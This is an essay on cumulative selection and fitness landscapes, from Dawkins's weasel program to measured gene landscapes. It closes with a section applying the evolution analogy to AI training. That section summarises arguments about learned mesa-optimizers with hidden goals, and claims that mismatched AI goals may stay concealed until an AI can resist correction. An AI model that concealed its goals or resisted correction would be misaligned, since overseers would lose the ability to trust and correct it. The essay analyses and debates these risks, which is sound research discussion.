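# Climbing Mount Improbable: cumulative selection and evolution as an analogy for optimization

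## How small selected steps can reach improbable designs

Mount Improbable is a metaphor for how natural selection produces complicated, well-fitted organs such as eyes and wings. The British evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins used it in *Growing up in the universe*, his 1991 Christmas Lectures at the Royal Institution in London, and built a book around it five years later. Natural selection is Charles Darwin's idea. Individuals of a species differ, some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and the offspring inherit those differences. Over many generations, the useful ones accumulate.

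In *Climbing Mount Improbable*, Dawkins (1996) describes a mountain with a sheer cliff on one side and a long, gentle slope on the other. Its height represents the combination of perfection and improbability in things like eyes and enzyme molecules. Explaining an eye by chance alone is like jumping from the foot of the cliff to the top. Dawkins agrees that this cannot happen, and he is impatient with people who mistake Darwinism for a theory of chance, which would obviously fail. He argues that a lineage can climb the slope over millions of years, with each step needing only a modest amount of luck.

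In Dawkins's analogy, evolution cannot go down the mountain, because "species can't get worse as a prelude to getting better" (quoted by the population geneticist Alan Rogers in *The Evidence for Evolution*, 2011). An animal with a slightly worse eye than its neighbours leaves fewer offspring now, even if its remote descendants might have had a much better eye.

Dawkins took the picture from the American geneticist Sewall Wright, who in the early 1930s described what biologists now call a fitness landscape, which maps each possible genotype (an organism's genetic makeup) to its reproductive success, pictured as height. Rogers gives a simplified version with bird beaks, where beak length runs along one edge of the map, beak depth runs along the other, and height shows how well a bird with that beak reproduces. Short, deep beaks are good for cracking hard seeds and long, shallow ones for probing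 in cracks, so the surface has two peaks, one higher than the other. Selection pushes a population uphill from wherever it starts. A population that starts beside the lower peak climbs it and stops there, however close the higher one may be. Such a stopping place is a local peak, where any single small change leads down, though higher points may exist elsewhere.

Computer scientists use the term hill climbing for a search that tries small changes and keeps those that improve the result. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, reviewing *Climbing Mount Improbable* in the London Review of Books, compared it to following calls of "warmer" and "colder". Such a search needs a supply of variation, a filter that passes some variants and stops others, and a memory of what passed. People tend to forget the memory, which in living things is the genes. Dawkins (1986), in *The Blind Watchmaker*, gives the example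 of waves sorting pebbles by size along a beach. Pebbles have no offspring, so nothing builds on the result. He calls this single-step selection, meaning selection among complete random attempts with nothing carried over between them. A cloud can drift into the shape of a weasel by similar luck, but the likeness disappears with the cloud because clouds do not produce more clouds of their own shape. In cumulative selection, each round starts from the survivors of the last, so small gains add up.

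Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, closely resembles cumulative selection. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer calculates which small change to every weight lowers the network's error, makes that change, and repeats the process from the new weights. Like natural selection, gradient descent builds on each gain and can stall where no small change helps, but it calculates the direction of each step, whereas selection depends on random variants.

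### The arithmetic of a 28-character phrase

Single-step selection keeps nothing from one attempt to the next, so it has almost no chance of producing even a short sentence. Dawkins illustrates this in *The Blind Watchmaker* with a monkey typing at random on a keyboard with 26 capital letters and a space bar. The target is a line from Hamlet, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including spaces. The monkey types 28 characters, and if any of them is wrong it starts again from nothing. Each character has a 1 in 27 chance of being right, so the whole line has a chance of 1 in 27^28, or about 1 in 10^40. Dawkins estimated that his computer would need roughly 10^30 years to produce the phrase this way. The number of possibilities is far larger for real molecules. One of the four chains in haemoglobin is a string of 146 amino acids of 20 possible kinds, which allows about 10^190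 different strings.

Now suppose that after each attempt the monkey keeps the letters that are right and redraws only the wrong ones. A given position is still wrong after *t* rounds with probability (26/27)^*t*, so the whole phrase is right by then with probability (1 − (26/27)^*t*)^28. The average wait is therefore about 105 rounds. On average, some 18 of the 28 letters are right by round 27, and the last few letters account for most of the remaining time.

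Doubling the length of the phrase to 56 characters raises the odds against a single random attempt from 10^40 to 10^80, but raises the average wait with letter-keeping only from about 105 rounds to about 123. A single random attempt must get every letter right at once, so the probabilities multiply, whereas letter-keeping retains each correct letter while the search continues for the others. Dawkins calls this "smearing out the luck" (*The Illusion of Design*, Natural History, 2005).

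Keeping every correct letter is a simplification of Dawkins's own program. The program in *The Blind Watchmaker* started from a random string of 28 characters and copied it repeatedly, with some chance of error. It compared the copies with the target phrase, chose the one that resembled it most, however slightly, and bred the next generation from that. Dawkins describes no protection for correct letters against miscopying, but a copy that lost one would usually lose out to a better sibling, which has much the same effect. In the first run, the winner of generation 20 read MELDINLS IT ISWPRKE Z WECSEL, generation 30 had reached METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL, and the program hit the target in generation 43. Two further runs took 64 and 41 generations. These counts are not directly comparable with 105, because each generation involved many copies and Dawkins gives neither their number nor the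 error rate. The first run took about half an hour in BASIC, and a version in Pascal took 11 seconds.

### What the phrase leaves out

The example has an obvious flaw, which Dawkins points out a page or two later. The program judges every string by its resemblance to a distant target that the programmer chose in advance. Evolution has no such target, and selection in each generation depends on survival and reproduction at the time. The creationist writers Werner Gitt and Carl Wieland raised the same objection in 1998, arguing that an intelligent person had put the answer in. TalkOrigins' *Claim CF011.1*, an entry in an online catalogue of replies to creationist arguments, answers that Dawkins offered the program to show how cumulative selection differs from single-step selection, not as a model of evolution as a whole. That is a fair reading of the book, but it also means that the program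 is not evidence that eyes or wings evolved.

Dawkins's next program in *The Blind Watchmaker* stored no target. It drew branching figures, which he called biomorphs, from nine numerical "genes". A child differed from its parent by one unit in one gene, so each figure had 18 possible mutant offspring. A person picked which one to breed from, so this was artificial selection, as in dog breeding. *Climbing Mount Improbable* (1996) describes a program that evolves spider webs. According to *Evolution* (1996), the botanist Ghillean Prance's review of the book in Times Higher Education, a computer generates webs and bombards them with simulated flies to measure how efficient the designs are. This is much closer to natural selection, because a web is judged by how many flies it catches now, regardless of what later webs may look like.

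In nature, the only filter is differential reproduction. Dawkins explains in *The Museum Of All Shells* that "selection pressure" from predators on antelopes to run faster just means that predators more often eat antelopes with genes for short legs, so those genes become rarer. Genes can also spread through relatives. A sterile worker bee has no young, but the genes behind its behaviour can spread because it helps to raise relatives who carry copies of them. Inclusive genetic fitness is therefore a fuller measure of an organism's success in spreading its genes than a count of its own young, because it includes copies carried by relatives.

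The weasel example has another convenient feature, which matters more than the target does. A string's score is its number of correct letters. Every string has 28 × 26 = 728 neighbours that differ from it in one character, and if *k* of its letters are wrong, exactly *k* of those neighbours score higher. Every string except the finished phrase therefore has at least one small step up, so the landscape has no local peaks below the target. If only the complete phrase earned a point, the landscape would be a flat plain with one spike, and the program would fail even though it still had its variation, filter and memory. Dawkins's argument therefore depends on a premise that arithmetic cannot establish, which is that each real organ had a path of intermediates, each useful to the animal that had it.

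### Whether the path exists

Critics of Darwin have long attacked the premise that each small step is useful. Dawkins quotes C. E. Raven on the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests and whose chick throws out the host's young. According to Raven, each habit is useless without the others, so they must all have appeared at once, against astronomical odds. Dawkins replies in *The Blind Watchmaker* that the parts are useful separately. An animal with half an eye may at least detect the general direction of a predator, while an animal with no eye is blind. The premise has to be supported case by case. It is convincing for the eye, because living animals have light-sensitive patches, shallow cups and pinhole eyes that all work, and a later calculation estimated how many small steps the whole series would take. For the cuckoo, it is only an assertion at that point in the book.

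Michael Denton made a more general form of the objection, which Rogers illustrates with a word game. A player can turn "rat" into "sum" by changing one letter at a time, passing through "rut" and "rum", so that every step is a word. Starting from "brain of a rat", the game soon stops, because "brain of a rut" means nothing. The longer the phrase, the fewer changes leave it meaningful. Denton concluded that each species sits on an island of function, and that selection can adjust the species but cannot move it to another island.

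Rogers thinks Denton is wrong that complex organs cannot evolve through useful stages, and he offers the eye as a counterexample. But he agrees that the landscape is rugged, and his evidence is poorly designed anatomy. The nerve that serves the voice box runs from the head down into the chest, loops round an artery and returns to the throat. In fish the same nerve takes a sensible route to the rearmost gill. As the artery sank into the chest in the descendants of fish, the nerve went with it, and in a giraffe it is now some 20 feet long where a foot would do. The tube that carries sperm from the testicle makes a similar detour round the tube from the kidney. Rogers illustrates this with a drawing by the biologist George Williams of a gardener whose hose has caught on a tree and who adds more hose instead of walking back round the tree. The detour persists because undoing it in small steps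 would mean going downhill on the landscape. The testes would have to migrate back into the body, where they would be too warm to make sperm well, and the males in between would have few offspring.

Dawkins's rule against going downhill may well describe how most adaptations arose, but it is less safe as a statement of what cannot happen. Although selection always pushes a population uphill, chance can outweigh selection when the population is small. Christina Burch and Lin Chao showed this with a virus that infects bacteria. They repeatedly cut the population to a single virus and let it regrow, until a harmful mutation had spread to every member by luck. When they then kept the population large, it regained its original fitness. It had crossed a valley and come up somewhere else rather than simply reversing the damage, because it lost the fitness in one large step and regained it in several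 small ones. Rogers points out that wild populations seldom survive a cut to one individual, and that the likely cases of valley-crossing in nature, such as Pacific snails whose shells switched from left-handed to right-handed coils, all have other possible explanations. He calls it an open question how much such crossings matter.

### Dennett's design space, cranes and skyhooks

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett generalised the argument in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Jorge Luis Borges had imagined a Library of Babel that holds every possible book. Dennett's Library of Mendel holds every possible genome, written as a sequence of DNA letters. The human genome has about three billion letters, with four choices for each, so the number of possible sequences of that length has about 1.8 billion digits. The library is part of what Dennett calls design space, the set of all possible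 designs, of which only a tiny part has ever existed. Blind sampling is hopeless in a space this large, but distances within it are short by comparison. The weasel library holds 10^40 strings, and no string is more than 28 single-letter changes from any other. Hill climbing can exploit these short distances if fitness rises along the way. Dennett admits that he has no precise mathematical definition of design space and offers it as a philosophical idea.

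He describes natural selection as an algorithm for moving through this space. He means that its steps are so simple they need no intelligence, that it works in any material that can copy itself with variations, and that it is guaranteed to produce a certain kind of result. He illustrates the guarantee with a knockout tournament of coin tosses. With 1,024 entrants, somebody must win ten tosses in a row, although nobody can say beforehand who. Similarly, given variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, some lineages will become better adapted, but that doesn't mean any particular species had to appear.

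The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked Dennett's book as ultra-Darwinian and complained that Dennett showed little understanding of evolutionary theory beyond natural selection. Gould was disputing how much of life's history natural selection explains, not the narrower claim that it can build an eye.

Dennett's other two terms, "crane" and "skyhook", classify explanations of design. A crane is a design-building process that arose from simpler processes and then speeds up or extends the building of design. Sexual reproduction is one of his examples, because selection produced it and it shuffles genes into new combinations for selection to work on. A skyhook is a supposed design-building process that needs no such origin. Dawkins in effect accuses creationists of relying on a skyhook. His standard reply to them, repeated in *The Illusion of Design*, is that any being able to design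 a living creature would have to be hugely complex itself and would also need explaining. Prance, who accepted evolution and remained a believer, asked in Times Higher Education how Dawkins could know that God has no part in the process. The mountain argument cannot settle that question. If the slopes exist, it shows that biology can do without a skyhook, but not that there is no skyhook.

Dennett puts human inventions in the same design space as organisms, but he and Dawkins differ over the word "designed". In the second of his 1991 lectures, summarised in the Royal Institution's *Designed and designoid objects* (1991), Dawkins calls a pebble simple, because physics alone shaped it, and a microscope designed, because people with foresight made it. He calls living things "designoid" because they look designed but are not. In his review *Climbing Mount Improbable*, Danny Yee (1996) thinks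 this is "just plain wrong" as a fundamental distinction, and cites Dennett's argument against drawing such a hard line.

Dawkins has since conceded part of this. In *The Illusion of Design* he still speaks of "true design", the kind in a flint tool or a jet plane, but he traces it to the human brain, which nobody designed and which natural selection produced. In Dennett's terms, the engineer is a crane. Dawkins can still defend a difference of method. An engineer can accept a worse stage because she foresees that it leads to a better one, or she can scrap a layout and start again, just as the gardener can walk back round the tree. The giraffe's nerve is the result when nobody can do this. But people often work without much foresight too. Rogers gives a good example in the plumbing of his old house, where a succession of plumbers, none of whom thought much about the house as a whole, left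 some pipes that lead nowhere and others that take improbable routes. Every one of those pipes is a designed object by Dawkins's definition, yet Rogers says the whole system looks a lot like the plumbing of the human body.

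## What calculations, simulations and measured genes show about the climb

### How long the eye's slope is

Dawkins's argument needs a path of useful intermediates, and Nilsson and Pelger (1994) estimated the length of that path for the eye in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*. They started from a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, with a transparent layer over it and a dark layer behind, and ended with an eye like a fish's, in which a lens focuses an image. First the patch sinks into a cup, so that light from different directions falls on different cells. The mouth of the cup then narrows, which sharpens the image, and part of the clear filling becomes denser until it works as a lens. They chose the route so that every change let the eye pick up more spatial detail, and assumed that selection always favours more detail.

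They measured the route in changes of 1%, for example to a length or a protein concentration, and counted 1,829 of them. That many 1% increases in the length of a single structure would make it about 80 million times longer (1.01^1,829 ≈ 80 million).

To turn steps into generations, they used a standard formula for how fast a trait responds to selection, R = h²iVm. Here R is the change in the trait's average per generation and m is the current average. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation that comes from inherited differences. The intensity of selection, i, is how far the average parent stands above the average animal, in standard deviations, and V is the standard deviation as a fraction of m. Nilsson and Pelger set h² at 0.5 and both i and V at 0.01, so that

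R = 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 × m = 0.00005m.

Each generation therefore multiplies the trait by 1.00005. Solving 1.00005^n = 1.01^1,829 for the number of generations, n, gives 363,992, or about 199 generations for each 1% step. At one generation a year, which is reasonable for a small sea animal, the whole eye takes less than 364,000 years to evolve.

The word "pessimistic" in their title is fair, because a selection intensity of 0.01 is very weak and they add up the steps as if each happened in turn, although in a real animal the cup could deepen while its mouth narrowed. If one of the three numbers were ten times too high, the answer would rise to 3.6 million years, still far less than the roughly half a billion years that animals have had eyes.

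But Nilsson and Pelger's calculation covers only the optics. It starts with working light-sensitive cells and leaves out the nerves and brain that an animal needs to use a better image. No population evolves in it and no mutations occur, although popular accounts, including Dawkins's, have described it as a computer simulation. By keeping V fixed, Nilsson and Pelger also assumed that after every step the population would again contain some animals with slightly deeper cups or denser lenses.

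### Whether evolution took the path

In his 1996 review for the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor accepted that Dawkins had shown how eyes and wings might have evolved through useful stages, but objected that a possible path isn't necessarily the actual one. He also suspected that "hidden constraints" limit which variants arise, and that these might explain more than selection does.

Fodor's best example is language. The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought children learned to speak by hill climbing, making noises at random and repeating whatever other people rewarded. Fodor pointed out that children learning English say "Who Mummy love?" but never "love Mummy who?". Adults don't have to weed out the second form, because something in the child has already excluded it. Fodor thought this kind of problem might be especially serious for the evolution of minds. Nobody knew how changes in brain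 structure alter mental abilities, so it was possible that gradual changes in a brain could make its abilities jump.

The Welsh writer Elaine Morgan replied in the letters page a few weeks later. She wrote that the most serious objection to Darwinism had always been that life could not have evolved that way, and Fodor had just conceded that it could. Nobody, she added, had proposed a credible alternative. She also thought it arbitrary to call the child's inborn grammar a constraint and not an adaptation, since its origin would still need explaining. A spider's web-building is inborn too, and living species show it at several stages of development. She wrote that no Darwinist denied that possible forms are limited, and that biologists know why an insect could never be a yard long.

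The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin had made a related criticism in 1979, in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on arches, with tapering triangular spaces called spandrels between them. The spandrels are a by-product of putting a dome on arches, but their mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of a similar mistake when they divided an animal into separate traits, invented a use for each, and invented another when one story failed. They accepted that selection matters, but wanted biologists to consider by-products, chance and the constraints of growth as well. Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* that a builder can fill those corners in several ways, so even the spandrels of St Mark's may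 owe their shape to the mosaics.

Morgan is more convincing about the eye. A constraint on variation can rule out some routes, but it doesn't explain why the surviving variants fit the laws of optics. She dismisses constraints too quickly, though. The giraffe's looping nerve shows that an animal's inherited layout can shape the result more than usefulness does. Fodor is right that Nilsson and Pelger's figure is about a route evolution could have taken. The evidence that evolution took a similar route comes from living animals with cup and pinhole eyes.

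### Evolving programs and irreducible complexity

The American biochemist Michael Behe argued in *Darwin's Black Box* (1996) that some systems have no such path. He called a system irreducibly complex if it has several interacting parts and stops working when any one of them is removed. His examples included a mousetrap and the bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail that bacteria swim with. A mousetrap without its spring catches no mice, and he argued that selection could not build a system like this directly by adding one part at a time. Behe conceded that such a system might arise indirectly, from parts that used to do other jobs, but he thought this very unlikely for complicated systems.

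This is hard to test on a real organ because the intermediates are long dead. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used computer programs instead and recorded every ancestor. In a software world called Avida, these programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. The first program was 50 instructions long and could only copy itself. A program that evolved the ability to perform one of nine logic functions ran faster and so left more copies. The easiest functions doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write took 19 instructions.

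EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The researchers ran another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them, even though these populations tried more variants on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Rewarding only EQU is like giving points in the weasel example only for the complete phrase. No particular simpler function was essential, however. When the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, in 36 different combinations, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations.

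The results of Lenski and colleagues bear directly on Behe's argument, though they do not mention him. In the population they studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. When the researchers disabled each instruction in turn, they found that 35 were necessary for EQU. By Behe's definition, those 35 instructions form an irreducibly complex system, yet the program's parent, which differed by a single mutation, could not perform EQU. The parts had accumulated earlier because they were useful for something else; 22 of the 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. So Behe's test, removing a part to see if the system fails, can show how a system works now but not whether it could have evolved.

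The researchers address the objection that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions, replying that evolutionary theory requires simpler functions to be useful. This is a good answer to the general claim that irreducible complexity blocks evolution. It doesn't settle anything about the flagellum, because the researchers chose to reward the simpler functions. Only the study of bacteria can show whether the flagellum's earlier stages were useful to ancient bacteria.

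A lineage sometimes loses fitness during the climb. EQU appeared at the 111th mutational step in that population's winning lineage, and 18 of those 111 steps had lowered fitness. Most did little harm, but step 110 destroyed one of the simple functions and cut fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever carried the resulting genotype. The next mutation produced EQU, and when the researchers undid step 110 in the successful program, EQU disappeared. In 3 of the 23 successful populations, they found that EQU depended on a mutation that was harmful when it appeared.

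Dawkins's rule against going downhill therefore holds better for whole populations than for individual lineages. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026), a review of the theory, describes how a population can leave a local peak without moving as a whole into the valley below it. A few carriers of a harmful mutation survive for a while, one of them produces a second mutation that more than makes up for the first, and the two spread together. This kind of crossing works best in large populations, unlike the one Burch and Chao's virus made. Sexual reproduction can prevent it by separating the two mutations, but this could not happen to the Avida programs because they were asexual.

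### Measuring a real landscape

Biologists can also build every intermediate between two versions of a gene and measure each one. Srivastava and colleagues describe an influential 2006 experiment on a gene that protects bacteria from an antibiotic. Five mutations separated a poor version of the resistance enzyme from a very good one. They can occur in 120 different orders, and resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them. Evolution can still reach the better enzyme by those 18 routes, but the result shows that most routes on a real landscape can be blocked.

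Much larger maps now exist. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, edited nine neighbouring DNA letters in a gene of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that makes the enzyme attacked by the antibiotic trimethoprim. Some changes at these positions make the bacterium resistant. Nine positions with four possible letters each give 4^9, or 262,144, variants. They grew all the variants together in a low dose of the drug and sequenced the mixture before and after to see which became more common. This gave them a fitness value for 99.7% of the variants. About 93% of those had an enzyme that didn't work.

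They then analysed the 135,178 variants that formed one connected region, made up of working versions and their immediate neighbours. It had 514 peaks, 408 of them lower than the ordinary, unmutated gene. When the researchers simulated a million climbs from random starting points, 76.5% ended on one of the 74 highest peaks (the top 14%), although Sewall Wright had feared that landscapes like this would leave populations stuck on poor peaks. The high peaks are far easier to reach, since climbs can reach a typical one from 69% of the region but a typical low peak from just 28 variants.

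Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes by Adaptive Walks*, checked whether this holds elsewhere. They reproduced the original figure almost exactly, and got 69.1% when they used the whole map, which has 4,055 peaks. They then ran the same test on five other maps, including one of a yeast gene and one of the coronavirus spike protein. Across the six landscapes, the share of climbs that reached the top 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. The share was about 25% on landscapes they generated with completely random heights, where neighbouring points are no more similar in height than distant ones. The lowest of the six results came from a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone, where climbing did only slightly better than on a random landscape.

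Li and Zhang also found a mistake that made the bacterial result look more surprising than it was. Papkou and colleagues had said that their region had about as many peaks as a completely random landscape would. When Li and Zhang shuffled the fitness values, they got about 5,900 peaks, more than ten times the real number. Shuffling only the values of the working variants still gave nearly three times the real number. The region was much smoother than Papkou and colleagues thought, and in Li and Zhang's models smoothness was the main thing that made high peaks easy to reach.

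These experiments are direct evidence that local peaks need not stop hill climbing in a real gene, and that how much they hinder it depends on the gene. But the six landscapes each cover only 4 to 15 variable positions, and Li and Zhang point out that real ones have vastly more. Nobody has measured a landscape anywhere near the size of the one an eye evolved on. The extra positions could well make climbing easier, since a variant that is a dead end when nine letters can change may have a way up when a tenth can change too.

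### Climbs too long to finish

Besides getting stuck, a climb can fail because it never ends, even on a mountain with one peak and no valleys. The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev brought this problem to biologists' attention in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), which adapted a theorem that Jiří Matoušek and Tibor Szabó had proved about search algorithms.

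The theorem is about landscapes with n positions, each of which has two possible states. Some of these landscapes have a single peak and, from every starting point, an uphill path to it of at most n steps. But a population that picks each uphill step at random will, with very high probability, need at least e^(cn^(1/3)) steps to reach the peak, where c is a positive constant. This number grows faster than any fixed power of n.

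In the weasel phrase, a correct letter stays correct, so 28 improvements are always enough. The number of steps is no longer limited by the number of positions when the value of one mutation depends on which others are present. A change that helps now may become harmful after another change, so that reversing it is an improvement, and later it may help again. The same position can flip back and forth repeatedly while fitness rises at every step. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, an account of Kaznatcheev's later work, compares this to turning the mountain into a maze.

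Kaznatcheev also proved a stronger result for a standard family of model landscapes, in which each position's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and on that of two others. On some of these landscapes, there are starting points from which every uphill path to any peak, even a low one, takes at least 2^(cn) steps. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*. They found that on many landscapes, the time a population takes to find a sequence with a new function grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even where selection favors changes toward such a sequence over a broad area.

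Srivastava and colleagues quote an example from Kaznatcheev's 2019 paper with only 120 genetic positions. Even if a new beneficial mutation took over the population every second, the climb would last longer than the time since the Big Bang.

However, these are worst cases, and Srivastava and colleagues say it is unknown whether such landscapes occur in nature at all, let alone whether they are common. They warn against drawing conclusions about real evolution from models this simplified, and say it is an open question how chance and valley-crossing would change the result. In *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019), Kaznatcheev also treats how common hard landscapes are as a question for experiments.

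Even if hard landscapes turn out to be common, they would barely weaken Dawkins's argument, which requires lineages to get a long way up the mountain but not to reach the top. They would be more of a problem for biologists who assume that a species in a stable environment is already at a peak. Kaznatcheev would like these biologists to think of organisms as always having room to improve. He cites experiments in which *E. coli* were still gaining fitness after more than 50,000 generations in an unchanging environment, though he admits that the bacteria might instead be moving from one easily reached peak to the next.

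## Natural selection as a model for the goals that AI training produces

Cumulative selection built brains as well as eyes, and brains have goals. Some people who worry about advanced AI see this as a precedent for AI training. They argue that for millions of years selection favoured whatever spread genes. Eating sweet things and having sex did that among our ancestors, so selection produced animals that wanted sugar and sex rather than animals that cared about spreading genes as such. For a long time this made little difference. Then people invented reliable contraception and sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, and they could satisfy the old wants without any benefit to their genes. AI training also favours whatever scores well on some measure. It may likewise produce systems with goals other than scoring well on that measure, and the difference may not show until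 those systems have new options.

### Two goals with the same score

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example of how this could happen. An agent learns to get through mazes and earns a point each time it reaches the door. Every door in training is red. Suppose that nothing else in the mazes is red, and compare an agent that heads for doors with one that heads for red things. Over 1,000 mazes they behave identically and earn 1,000 points each. Training based only on the score therefore doesn't favour either agent, however finely it can adjust the weights. Which one it produces depends on other things, such as whether a network learns to detect redness more easily than door shapes. In a new maze with a blue door and a red object in the corner, the door-seeker still scores, while the red-seeker navigates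 just as skilfully to the red object and earns no point.

The trainer can fix this fault by varying the colours, but has to think of colour first. If 50 of the 1,000 training mazes have a blue door and a red object elsewhere, the red-seeker earns 950 points and the door-seeker still earns 1,000, so training favours the door-seeker.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. Gradient descent is one, because it searches through possible weights. They call it the base optimizer, and they call the measure it optimizes the base objective. If the resulting network also runs a search, for example by comparing plans, it is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite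 of *meta*) with an objective of its own. That objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training, and nobody writes it down. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the two objectives. Outer misalignment occurs when the base objective itself fails to capture what the programmers intended.

A network could also reach red doors through a set of habits, without searching for anything. Hubinger and colleagues said the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood.

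"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses evolution as an example of a base optimizer, with inclusive genetic fitness as roughly its objective and human brains as mesa-optimizers. Plants are not mesa-optimizers, because they only carry out responses that selection has already filtered. A caveat in a footnote says that the analogy is unlikely to survive "intense scrutiny" and serves only to explain the concepts and, to some extent, as an existence proof. That seems about right, since the human case shows that hill climbing can produce a capable mind whose goals differ from the measure that shaped it, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

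Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put more weight on the analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", uses evolution as a cautionary tale against the natural assumption that constant selection for friendly responses will produce friendly AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however it is trained. This conclusion requires more than the evolution analogy, and they also argue that some mismatches will stay hidden until an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs, and that developers must have everything right before an AI is powerful enough to resist correction.

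Sucralose is a poor example of evolved desires diverging from reproductive success, and contraception is a much better one. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that where food is plentiful, a taste for sugar leads to obesity, which harms health and fertility. A sweetener without calories may therefore increase people's reproductive success.

### How alike the two hill climbers are

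Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that, under certain conditions, the difference between random mutations and the calculated steps of gradient descent disappears on average. Their procedure changes every weight of a network by a small random amount and measures the error again. It always keeps a change that lowers the error and sometimes keeps one that raises it, with a lower probability the larger the increase.

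The reason is easiest to see with a single weight. Suppose that raising the weight increases the error at a rate *g*, and that each mutation moves it up or down by a small amount *s*, with equal chances. The procedure always keeps a downward move. It keeps an upward move with probability of about 1 − β*sg*, where β is the strictness of the filter. The average move is then

½(−*s*) + ½*s*(1 − β*sg*) = −½β*s*²*g*.

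The blind jumps up and down cancel, except for a remainder proportional to the slope. That remainder is exactly the step gradient descent would take with a learning rate of ½β*s*². Whitelam and colleagues proved the equivalent result for any number of weights, in the limit of very small mutations. A single run follows gradient descent plus random noise, which averages out over many runs. If the filter rejects every change that raises the error, the average step has the same direction but a different length. Simulations with shallow and deep networks showed the same correspondence for mutations of ordinary size.

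So blind mutation does not by itself undermine the analogy, though it may make optimization much slower. But Whitelam and colleagues studied one network at a time, with a fixed measure of error and mutations that acted directly on the weights, whereas real evolution involves a population and mutations that act on genes. They say that more complicated schemes, with interacting populations or changing network structures, do not correspond to simple gradient descent.

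The genes matter more than the population here, because a genome only sets up a brain, which then learns. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts each of a model's weights directly. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times the size of the genome.

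Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, think this difference ruins the analogy. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they compare evolution to training one algorithm that then trains a network. In that case, they say, it is no surprise if the network's quirks are hard to predict from the outer algorithm's objective. They think gradient descent is more like learning within a lifetime, since both change the connections that produce behaviour. In that sense, they write, "You do get what you train for." For example, a person who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

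Yudkowsky and Soares had already drawn the opposite conclusion from the same difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement. They argue that looking friendly helped our ancestors survive, but a genome is too small to hold a complete guide to when pretending would help, so making people who really were friendly was a simple solution. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it depends less on that shortcut.

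Barnett and colleagues are right that gradient descent controls a network's behaviour in training much more tightly than selection controls an animal's. But as the maze shows, this control does not determine how the network will behave elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares are less convincing when they explain where human honesty came from, and they admit that biologists are still guessing about how human values evolved. If the difference between genomes and weights is as important as they say, it also makes humans a less useful precedent for AI.

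### Whether fitness was ever the target

The writer Kaj Sotala objects to the argument's first step in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Suppose a breeder of moths prefers light ones. In Sotala's example, the light version of a gene leaves 45 copies in the next generation for every copy in this one, and the dark version leaves 32.5. The breeder is selecting for lightness, and these figures, which are the two versions' fitness, only measure how strong that selection is.

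In the wild, the trait that selection favours keeps changing. Factory soot once made dark moths harder for birds to see in English cities, and cleaner air later favoured light ones. In some bacteria, the favoured trait cycles. Making a poison and its antidote is an advantage while few bacteria do it. Once every survivor is immune, making the poison wastes energy, and once the poison is gone, so does making the antidote. When no bacterium has the antidote any more, making the poison is an advantage again. Sotala contrasts this with training a network to classify pictures, where the target stays the same.

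He also doubts that contraception broke a link between human desires and reproduction. Foragers limited their families long before contraception existed, often by infanticide, so a desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children. People also want children for their own sake, and in a 2022 survey he cites, 78% of respondents had or wanted them. He thinks training an AI to care about people is like selecting humans to care about their offspring, a trait that has lasted well. On this view, evolution is weak evidence that good goals survive as abilities grow.

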